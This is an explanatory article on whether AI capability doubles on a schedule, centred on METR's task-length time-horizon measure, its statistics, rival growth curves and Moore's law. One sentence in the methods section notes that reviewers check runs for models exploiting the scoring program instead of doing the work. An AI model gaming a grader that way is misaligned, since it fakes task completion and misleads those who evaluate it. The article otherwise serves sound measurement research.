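# Does AI double on a schedule? Growth in language-model capability and use, and the limits of extrapolating it

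## What it means to say that AI doubles on a schedule

A doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. Researchers, companies and journalists use doubling times to describe the growth of artificial intelligence (AI), saying that what the best systems can do, or the number of people who use them, doubles every so many months. The best-known figure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR (2026) reported that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) write that AI is advancing exponentially and, at seven months per doubling, will be over a thousand times as capable within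 six years, though they add that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks.

A constant rate is useful to planners because it lets them put dates on future events. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times article, investors study METR's chart for signs that the boom is fading or speeding up, and chief executives have changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. The article also says that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping the curve rising, though this is probably not their only motive, since they also need chips to serve existing customers. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, point to smaller decisions, such as what to study and which career to enter. The pace of progress also matters for safety rules. According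 to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the AI company Anthropic has a threshold in its safety policy that it meets when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, provided that AI's own contribution plausibly explains the change.

### Models and benchmarks

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore write answers, essays or computer code. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is a product that lets people converse with a language model. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, so the models that count as frontier change as companies release new ones. The doubling occurs across successive models, not within a single model. METR's data, as Ge, Bastani and Bastani used them, cover 28 models, and the trend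 line runs through the 15 that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025.

Researchers compare models by scoring them on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks. Most benchmarks yield a percentage, which cannot keep doubling because it stops at 100. For example, O'Neill and colleagues cite a framework for general intelligence on which GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. The score slightly more than doubled in about two years, but doubling again would take it past 100%. Task length has no such upper limit, which is one reason METR's measure, the time horizon, became the usual basis for claims about doubling.

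### The arithmetic of a doubling time

Let x₀ be the size of a quantity at the start and T its doubling time. After a time t the quantity has gone through t/T doublings, so

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T).

This is exponential growth, meaning that the quantity rises by the same percentage in every period of equal length. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/T, the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T. An exponential is therefore straight on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by a fixed amount. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. Some authors write the same curve as x₀ · e^(gt), where the growth rate g is 0.693/T.

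With T in months, the multiple gained in a year is 2^(12/T).

| Doubling time | Multiple after one year | Multiple after three years | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 20 years |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 10 years |
| 7 months | 3.3 | 35 | 5.8 years |
| 6 months | 4 | 64 | 5 years |
| 4 months | 8 | 512 | 3.3 years |
| 3.6 months | 10 | 1,024 | 3 years |

Small changes in T have large effects because T is in the exponent. Four months and 3.6 months differ by about twelve days, but after three years the faster curve is twice as high. The Star gave "three to four months" as the recent pace of METR's measure. Over three years, doubling every three months produces a 4,096-fold gain, compared with 512-fold for doubling every four months.

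Statistical error compounds in the same way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes a METR estimate of 131 days per doubling since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. Over three years, those limits imply gains of roughly 1,200-fold and 110-fold, about a tenfold difference even if growth stays exponential.

### Other curves that could fit

Growth need not be exponential, and the alternatives part ways most sharply in the future, where nobody has data. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how one equation covers several of them. Let A be some measure of capability and let its rate of change be k · A^r. With r = 1, growth is proportional to what has already accumulated, and the result is an exponential. With r = 0 the level of A makes no difference to its growth, and the result is linear:

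x(t) = x₀ + ct.

A linear quantity gains the same amount in each period. Its doublings get longer, each taking twice as long as the one before.

With r greater than 1, growth is faster than exponential and each doubling takes less time than the last. For r = 2 the formula is

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − t/t*),

where t* is a date at which the curve becomes vertical. The first doubling uses up half the time to t*, the second a quarter, the third an eighth. Milder versions behave alike in the end. Suppose the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than its predecessor. The doubling times then add up to 70 months, however many doublings one counts. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite; the formula must fail somewhere before t*. Ord also shows that shrinking doublings need not lead to a vertical line at all. If A grows at the rate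 A · log A, successive doublings might take 7, 4.1, 2.9 and 2.3 months, and that series has no finite sum. Capability would rise ever faster and still take forever to reach infinity. The reason for taking such curves seriously is that AI now helps to build AI, so that the output of the process feeds back into its speed.

The other rival is the logistic curve, an S-shape that begins almost as an exponential and levels off at a ceiling K:

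x(t) = K / (1 + 2^(−(t − m)/T)).

Here m is the midpoint, the date when x reaches half of K, and T is the doubling time at the start. Ord describes the mechanism as an exponential with a small extra term that slows growth, as overcrowding does in an animal population. This term reduces the growth rate by 1% when x is a hundredth of K, and by half at the midpoint.

The next table compares an exponential with a logistic curve. Both start at about 1 and double every seven months at first. The logistic has a ceiling of 1,024, which puts its midpoint at month 70.

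| Month | Exponential | Logistic | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| 14 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.4% |
| 28 | 16 | 15.8 | 1.5% |
| 42 | 64 | 60.2 | 6% |
| 56 | 256 | 205 | 20% |
| 70 | 1,024 | 512 | 50% |
| 84 | 4,096 | 819 | 80% |
| 98 | 16,384 | 964 | 94% |

For three and a half years the curves differ by 6% or less, and measurements of AI are much too imprecise to detect that difference. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, the upper end of METR's confidence interval was 2.3 times the central estimate, even after METR had added longer tasks to make the estimate more precise. If that model were the only evidence, an error that large could hide the logistic curve's whole shortfall at its midpoint. The height of the ceiling is even harder to estimate from early data, because raising it tenfold, to 10,240, moves the logistic value at month 42 only from 60.2 to 63.6.

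METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also says that small differences in early data can produce wildly different ceilings. METR rejects the logistic curve as well, because it has seen no sign of slowing. The absence of slowing is fair evidence against a midpoint far in the past, but it has little bearing on whether one lies two years ahead. Ge and colleagues, who fitted an S-curve to METR's data and put the midpoint in June 2025, concede that the data alone cannot rule out either shape.

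### Moore's law as the model

The idea that a technology can advance on a schedule comes mostly from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a cofounder of Intel, drew a line through five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, recalled that the points lay close to a straight line on logarithmic paper and that complexity was doubling every year. He extended the line by ten years, from some 60 components to about 65,000, without expecting much precision. Chips made over the following decade fell fairly close to the line.

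In 1975 Moore revised the doubling period. He attributed past growth to larger chips, finer lines, and better use of the space on each chip. Better use of space accounted for about half the progress, and the newest memory chips left almost no room for more of it. Moore therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years, but only after five more years at the old pace, because Intel was preparing denser memory chips of the same design. Those chips never reached the market as memories because stray radiation from their packaging corrupted the stored data, and the slowdown came at once. Moore had calculated the slowdown correctly but mistimed it because he relied on inside knowledge of Intel's next few products.

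The Star's account omits this revision and has chips doubling roughly every year for more than 50 years. Starting from the 32,000 components of 1975, yearly doubling would have led to chips with about 34 billion components by 1995. Doubling every two years leads to about 33 million, and in 1995 the industry was preparing to sell 64-megabit memory chips.

Mollick (2006), a history of Moore's law, argues that it was never one law. The first version concerned the number of components per chip at which each component cost least. By the early 1980s people read it as a rule about memory density, and a popular later version had computer performance doubling every eighteen months. On Mollick's account, the law seemed accurate because people revised it whenever the industry changed. The law also influenced the industry, because companies turned its predictions into production goals. Laws (2015), in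 *Moore's Law@50*, quotes Craig Barrett, Intel's chief executive at the time, as saying in 2002 that the company did not accept growing complexity "as an excuse not to keep it going". AI companies also compete over METR's scores, but trying to beat a rival's latest result is less binding than building factories to a shared timetable.

Keeping to the timetable became more and more expensive. A typical piece of chip-making equipment cost Intel about $12,000 in 1968, and in 1995 Moore expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years. He also extrapolated the industry's sales as a share of world output, from 0.1% in 1986 to 1% by about 2005, 10% by about 2025, and 100% by the middle of the century. Since the last figure was impossible, growth in sales had to level off, and Moore concluded that money would come to determine how fast the technology advanced.

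### Inputs, capability and adoption

Moore's speech covered exponential trends in components per chip, the cost of making them, and sales. Talk of AI "doubling" also mixes several quantities. Inputs are what developers put into a model, chiefly computing power, money and researchers' work. Capability is what the finished model can do, and adoption is how many people use it or how much they use it. Any one of these can double without the others growing.

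Inputs and capability are easy to confuse because their recent growth rates are similar. O'Neill and colleagues report that the computing power used to train frontier models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, while METR's task length doubled every seven months. These similar rates do not mean that one unit of computing power produces one unit of capability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of agreements to restrain AI development, models a much less direct relationship. In its model, computing power doubles every six months, but research capacity grows only with the square root of computing power, so it doubles once a year. Capability growth accelerates because better models speed up the research that improves them. Capability takes about 15 months to cover the first half of its scale and about three months to cover the second. These numbers are assumptions,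 not measurements, but they show how steady growth in computing power can produce very uneven growth in capability.

Better methods can also raise capability without more computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in METR's task length and computing power for the rest. By that estimate, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to about 15 months if computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly, though, because researchers need computing power to test new methods.

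Adoption depends on different factors. A company can gain millions of users by cutting its price or adding a chatbot to an app people already have, without changing the model. And a model can improve greatly at the software, machine-learning and security tasks that make up most of METR's test without giving someone who asks it for recipes any reason to use it more. The number of users is also limited by the world's population. A service with one billion users would approach that limit after three doublings, which would take 21 months at seven months per doubling.

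## How task length is used to measure capability

As a percentage score nears 100, even important gains look small. Going from 90% to 98% raises the score by less than a tenth but removes four-fifths of the errors. Researchers can replace a benchmark on which models score near 100% with a harder one, but the old and new scores don't form a single series. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human to complete, a measure that in principle means the same thing for old and new sets of tasks.

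### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR starts by choosing tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result pass or fail. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical tasks. The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.

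METR then pays professionals to do the tasks and times them. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. For times of one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two hours and twenty minutes. Nguyen and Fithian say there are typically about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

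These lengths may be too long or too short. METR thinks they probably overstate the time an expert would need on the job, because the people it hires are new to each task, like a new hire or a freelancer, and don't already know the project. But METR also leaves failed attempts out of the average, which may make the lengths too short, because a person who gives up after five hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the failures included, and the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

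Next, METR connects each model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions, and tunes this setup on a small practice set. It then runs the model on each task in the main set, usually six or eight times, with limits on time and on how much text the model may process. Reviewers check the runs for cases in which the model exploited the scoring program instead of doing the work. The process takes at least one or two weeks per model.

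The last step turns passes and fails into one number. For each model METR fits the curve

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t,

where t is the length of a task in human time and p is the model's chance of completing it. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, and its logarithm here is the natural one. Two numbers describe the model. A higher α means better odds at every length, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. Because METR's tasks come in families of similar problems, it reduces the weight of tasks from large families, so that a family of 16 counts four times as much as a single task and not 16 times.

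The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives even odds of success. The logarithm of even odds is zero, so log₂ t = α/β and the horizon is 2^(α/β). If α = 7 and β = 1, with t in minutes, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, whose natural logarithm is 1.39. Setting 7 − log₂ t equal to 1.39 gives log₂ t = 5.61, so the 80% horizon is about 49 minutes.

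Two models can have the same 50% horizon but differ greatly in reliability. The table compares the example with a model whose success rate falls half as steeply as tasks get longer.

| Task length | Success with α = 7, β = 1 | Success with α = 3.5, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 95% | 82% |
| 32 minutes | 88% | 73% |
| 64 minutes | 73% | 62% |
| 128 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 27% | 38% |
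| 512 minutes | 12% | 27% |
| **80% horizon** | **49 minutes** | **19 minutes** |

Real models have been closer to the right-hand column. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, reported METR's first figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.56. For GPT-5 to succeed four times out of five, tasks therefore have to be less than a fifth as long as those it completes half the time.

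METR does not publish a 99% horizon, though many uses of software need that much reliability. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a single faulty task could distort the result. Even the 80% figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The formula predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, but real models occasionally fail them, and fitting the curve to those failures makes all of it shallower. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows this effect for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. Changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its record. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

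### What a horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though people often take it to mean that a model can work alone for that long. METR measures the difficulty of the task and does not report how long the model takes, which depends on the computers and the scaffold. On tasks they complete, models are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would build it in stages. A model with a two-hour horizon might therefore finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. If a model runs unattended all night, its horizon can't be judged from that without knowing how long a person would have needed to produce the same work.

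When a model succeeds on 50% of tasks of a given length, much of the variation in its results comes from differences between the tasks rather than chance on each attempt. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a failed attempt therefore helps less than a 50% success rate would suggest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. When one model attempted the same task repeatedly, its runs all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

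A task also has to be a single piece of work to count as long. By METR's definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. How well such tasks represent ordinary jobs is a separate question, which depends on how realistic the tasks are.

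### The suites and the 16-hour limit

METR's first suite, TH1, had 170 tasks in March 2025, only 14 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the January 2026 revision, TH1.1, which added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and corrected 53. Of its 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

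METR also measured 14 of the older models again, and several scores changed substantially. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributes most of the change to the new selection of tasks and to random variation between runs, and a smaller part to a change of testing software. A horizon therefore depends on the task suite as well as the model, so a TH1 figure for one model should not be compared with a TH1.1 figure for another.

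TH1.1 was almost too easy within weeks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, less than half the interval's upper bound. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite.

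To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, including many that the model usually fails. On the shallower curve in the table, a model with a 16-hour horizon would still complete 38% of 32-hour tasks. A suite that stops at 30 hours would therefore cover only the part of the curve where such a model succeeds more than 38% of the time, and METR would have to estimate the rest from the formula.

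With so few long tasks, each one also has a large effect on the estimate. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR removed those tasks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. The drop for Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from a handful of machine-learning tasks at which it was unusually good. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the scores genuine.

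The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain. METR's analysis found that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. With this much noise, some tasks rank among the longest partly because someone overestimated their length, which inflates the horizons of the best models. When METR tested this by treating every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task, the horizons of recent models fell by 10% to 15%. The choice of tasks in the suite creates much more uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Exaggerated task lengths alone therefore don't explain the long horizons, but a measured horizon of 20 hours on TH1.1 is still hard to distinguish from one of 12 or 40.

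METR released its next suite, TH2, on 20 November 2026. In the title of the accompanying report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. METR also tried the models on work that calls for judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

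Longer tasks let a test measure higher levels of capability, but few people will spend several weeks on a timed exercise. The more open-ended a task is, the harder it is for a program to judge the result. Researchers can estimate task lengths and use human graders instead, but this adds error to each data point.

### Equal multiples, unequal gains

METR's curve assumes that each time the human time for a task doubles, the task gets harder for a given model by the same amount. On a chart of horizons, going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore counts as the same step as 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold increases. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's public data for the 228 tasks of TH1.1 and 26 models, the latest being Claude Mythos.

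Their method comes from educational testing, where item-response theory estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time, from the record of who answered what correctly. Here the models are the students and the tasks are the questions. For comparison they used a version of METR's formula in which all models share one β. METR had already found that this version predicts unseen results better than a separate slope for each model. They then replaced the straight line in log₂ t with a spline, a flexible curve built from smoothly joined pieces:

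log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t).

The function f converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. It is the same for every model, and it can rise at different rates but never falls. A second, more elaborate version also lets each task's difficulty vary around f, and accounts for similarities between tasks in the same family and between repeated runs of the same task.

The spline is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that stretch, the time a task takes a person does little to predict whether a model will complete it. So moving the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps cover the same distance on METR's chart.

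A flexible curve always fits the data used to draw it at least as well as a stiff one, so a better fit alone would be weak evidence. Nguyen and Fithian therefore used cross-validation. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each version on four groups, and scored its predictions for the fifth. One of their measures, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the model succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Another measure penalises confident mistakes more heavily, and two more test the 50% and 80% horizons directly. They calculated all four measures under three ways of weighting the tasks, and both spline versions beat the straight line on all 12 resulting scores.

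Much of the advantage, however, comes from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of these, the new estimate falls outside METR's original 95% confidence interval. For most individual models, the comparison is too noisy to show a difference, and the evidence is persuasive only when the models are pooled. For the strongest models, the straight line and the spline nearly coincide.

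The finding therefore mainly affects how to read the middle of METR's chart. Under TH1.1, the horizon grew from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. That is about four doublings, and roughly three of them lie in the flat stretch, so progress in those two years looks less impressive. The later growth from one hour to twelve is still meaningful, although the evidence for it is limited by the small number of long tasks.

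Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. Neither their fits nor METR's use release dates, so the formula cannot have produced the trend. When they plotted each model's estimated ability, α, instead of its horizon and rescaled the result, the points landed almost exactly on METR's chart, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. The estimate of α draws on a model's results over the whole suite, so one flat stretch hardly affects it. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of steadily rising ability even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

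Nobody yet knows the shape of f for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight line to continue for tasks beyond the 30 hours covered by TH1.1. If difficulty levelled off somewhere between a day and a month, horizons would rise sharply with little change in ability. If it steepened, horizons would stall while models kept improving. Under the straight-line formula, either change would look like a shift in the pace of progress.

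### Whether capability has a unit

News reports tend to leave out the tasks. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that METR had found AI gets "twice as good" about every seven months. METR found that the tasks AI can handle get twice as long in that time. Treating the two claims as equivalent assumes that ability can be measured as an amount, and that a model that can handle tasks twice as long has twice as much ability.

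Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale for measuring how much capability has improved. That would take an interval scale, on which each unit stands for the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius stands for the same increase in temperature. Benchmarks provide only an order. If one model outscores another, that is some evidence that it is more capable, but a small difference in score could reflect a huge difference in capability or almost none. For some achievements, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative, and Lewis regards a higher rate as a mere bonus. An ordering is not enough to determine whether progress is speeding up or stalling.

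Saying that something is a certain number of times as capable requires a scale with a true zero, which Lewis's interval scale lacks. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, because zero on that scale is only the freezing point of water. O'Neill and colleagues' forecast of a thousandfold gain in six years requires a true zero, as does the claim that models in 2030 will be 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4. A seven-month doubling time gives that 5,000-fold increase in a little more than seven years.

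Applied to task length, the figure means that a model in 2030 will have an even chance of completing a software project that would take a skilled newcomer about 290 hours, or seven 40-hour weeks. That is five thousand times GPT-4's three and a half minutes. Under TH1, GPT-4's horizon was 5.4 minutes, so the same multiple gives 11 weeks. Either prediction could be checked in 2030, given suitable tasks. About three of the 12 doublings would again come from the flat stretch between GPT-4's level and 30 minutes.

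As a measure of capability, the figure depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. One could equally well measure capability by the logarithm of the horizon, which is α/β in METR's formula and the height on a logarithmic chart. With time in minutes, GPT-4 scores 1.8 and the 2030 model 14.1, nearly eight times as much. With time in seconds, the scores are 7.7 and 20.0, and the ratio drops to 2.6, although the models and their test results are the same. On this scale capability also rises in a straight line, by one unit per doubling of the horizon. The data can therefore establish that task length grows exponentially, but not whether capability itself grows exponentially or linearly.

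Defenders of the horizon usually argue that people at least understand human time. Cotra, who works at METR, considers it the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive. Nguyen and Fithian, who have no tie to METR, call the use of an outside scale the key idea of METR's chart and cite the Lexile system, which does the same for reading ability, as a precedent. The alternative they mention, the Epoch Capabilities Index, draws on many more benchmarks, but its points correspond to nothing outside the index. An employer has some idea of what handing over a four-hour programming task means, and can see when a prediction about such tasks has failed.

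This defence holds as long as the claim is stated in hours. It addresses Lewis's complaint that scores have no meaning in themselves, but it does not show that a model with an eight-hour horizon is twice as capable as one with a four-hour horizon. It also holds only where the time a task takes people predicts how difficult it is for models. That time is a good predictor on METR's software tasks, except for those that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. METR found only a weak relationship on a set of video-understanding tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian suggest that robotics may need a different measure.

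Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than they affect comparisons between models. If METR's contractors all took twice as long as they should have, every task length and every horizon would be doubled, but the ratio between any two models' horizons would stay the same. ErnestScribbler found that an error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. An error that grows with task length, however, would also distort the trend. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, the long tasks would look too short and growth in the horizons would look too slow. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would show whether this happened.

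## Fitting a doubling time, and the rival curves

METR gets its doubling time from a second regression, which treats the models' horizons as data. It plots the base-2 logarithm of each frontier model's 50% horizon against the model's release date and finds the straight line

log₂ h = a + b · d

that lies closest to the points. Here h is the horizon, d is the release date in days, and a and b set the line's height and slope. The closest line is the one for which the squared vertical distances from the points add up to the smallest total. A rise of one unit in log₂ h is one doubling, so b is the number of doublings per day and 1/b is the doubling time. A slope of 0.005 means a doubling every 200 days.

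A doubling time can be calculated from two models. On TH1.1, GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released 877 days later, has one of 214 minutes. That is a 61-fold increase, or 5.9 doublings, which gives a doubling time of 148 days. On TH1, the same models have horizons of 5.4 and 138 minutes, which gives a doubling time of 188 days.

A regression uses all the models, but those near either end of the period affect the slope of the line most, while one in the middle mainly raises or lowers it. Of the 15 frontier models that Ge and colleagues used from METR's data, three came out before 2023 and ten between May 2024 and November 2025. The three oldest therefore have a large effect on the long-run rate.

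METR's line had an R² of 0.98, which is strong evidence of a trend but weak evidence about its shape. Horizons grew from seconds to hours over the period, and almost any curve that climbed fairly steadily through so wide a range would also have a high R².

### The published figures

METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 METR published six doubling times, one for each combination of two task suites and three starting dates, and gave 95% confidence intervals for three of them.

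| Models released | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days |
| 2023 to 2025 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 to 2025 | 109 days | 89 days |

The slowest of these rates multiplies the horizon by less than four in a year, and the fastest by about seventeen.

METR calculates the intervals by drawing task families, tasks and runs at random from its own data, allowing repeats, and redoing the calculation for each draw. The intervals therefore account for luck in the choice of tasks, but not for the effect of using a different starting date, list of models or kind of curve, each of which can matter as much.

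The long-run TH1.1 figure still uses the TH1 horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because METR did not retest those models. This is probably one reason the figure hardly changed, though the points fit a straight line slightly less well than before.

For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time is 131 days on the new suite, TH1.1, down from 165 on TH1. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, although a doubling time that is a fifth shorter means about 26% more doublings per year. The new figure is just inside the old interval, but METR warns that this is only limited reassurance. The interval shows how far the result might move with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas 155 of TH1.1's 228 tasks came from TH1. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a somewhat different spread of difficulty, so that the two suites track slightly different trends.

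These figures also predate a correction. Until March 2026, METR's software fitted each model's success curve using a regression with an added penalty, so it did not find the best-fitting curve (METR, 2026). Such penalties usually make the curves shallower, which moves the horizons. An error that moved every horizon by the same percentage would not change the doubling time, so the correction affects the trend only if it moved some models' horizons by a larger percentage than others.

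The Star's "three to four months" for the recent doubling time falls between the TH1.1 figures of 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024. The tasks changed between TH1 and TH1.1, and Kinniment and colleagues changed them again with TH2 in November 2026, so a doubling time measured on TH2 isn't directly comparable with the older ones.

### What moves the estimate

The starting date has the largest effect in the table. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes on TH1.1, to a task that takes a person a working month (167 hours) requires five more doublings. These would end in mid-2028 at 197 days each, in September 2027 at 131 days, and in February 2027 at 89 days. All three rates come from METR's data up to the end of 2025.

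Shorter windows follow recent changes more closely but contain fewer models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) raised the possibility that horizons had doubled every four months in 2024. A month later, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gave about 185 days, or six months, for the same year, 135 days for 2025 up to August, and 210 days for the whole record. METR's list has only five frontier models from 2024, so a gap of this size between the two estimates for that year is unsurprising. A longer window gives a steadier estimate, but if the pace has changed, it averages the old pace with the new.

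The fitted trend also depends on which models are included. METR uses only models that were state of the art when they were released, which were 17 of the 33 it had measured on TH1 and 11 of the 14 on TH1.1. It does not test every strong model. By August 2026 it had published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and it asks readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. If a model that would have set a record is missing, recent growth can look slower than it was.

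*How to game the METR plot*, a post on LessWrong, objects that METR mainly adds models it expects to push the frontier, and that developers actively try to improve on this kind of task. If one also assumes a logistic success curve, the post argues, the steady doubling follows "almost tautologically". Choosing only record-holders does guarantee a rising line, but it doesn't guarantee a straight one or determine whether the next doubling takes three months or three years. The success curve can't produce the trend either, because METR fits it without using release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out.

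*How to game the METR plot* also makes a stronger argument. The best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range, whose topics were public. A developer that trained its models on those topics, even by accident, could raise their scores without improving them as much on other tasks. That would inflate only the newest points and make the estimated doubling time too short. One reader replied that the case for exponential growth also rests on the six earlier years and on similar trends in other data. That evidence does support exponential growth in general, but it gives less support to a rate calculated from 2024 and 2025 alone.

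METR has tested several other mixes of tasks. The long-run trend combines tasks that take people hours with 66 very short ones, which were needed to measure early models. Without the short tasks, the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for 2019 to 2025. METR also found exponential growth in other fields, including computer use and self-driving, though with very different horizons. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with estimated human times, it found a doubling time of under three months. The evidence for exponential growth is therefore broader than the evidence for any particular rate.

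The 80% horizon offers less independent support than it seems to. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported a similar trend for it, with horizons about a fifth as long as those at 50%. But in METR's formula, the ratio between a model's two horizons depends only on the steepness of its success curve. If steepness stays about the same across models, the two trend lines must be roughly parallel. METR (2026) acknowledges that the two estimates are not fully independent, because the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately.

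### Errors in the human times

METR's regression treats task lengths as exact, though they are uncertain. In the reanalysis of 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler carried that uncertainty through both regressions. This widened the confidence intervals around the horizons by 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, even in the variation that moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

The logarithm explains the difference. If every horizon is too long by a factor c, then

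log₂(c · h) = log₂ c + log₂ h,

and every point moves up by the same distance. The line moves up with them and its slope stays the same. Counting failed human attempts did not raise every horizon by the same factor, but the gap between the largest increase, 47%, and the smallest, 28%, is only a fifth of a doubling, while GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are six and a half doublings apart on TH1.1.

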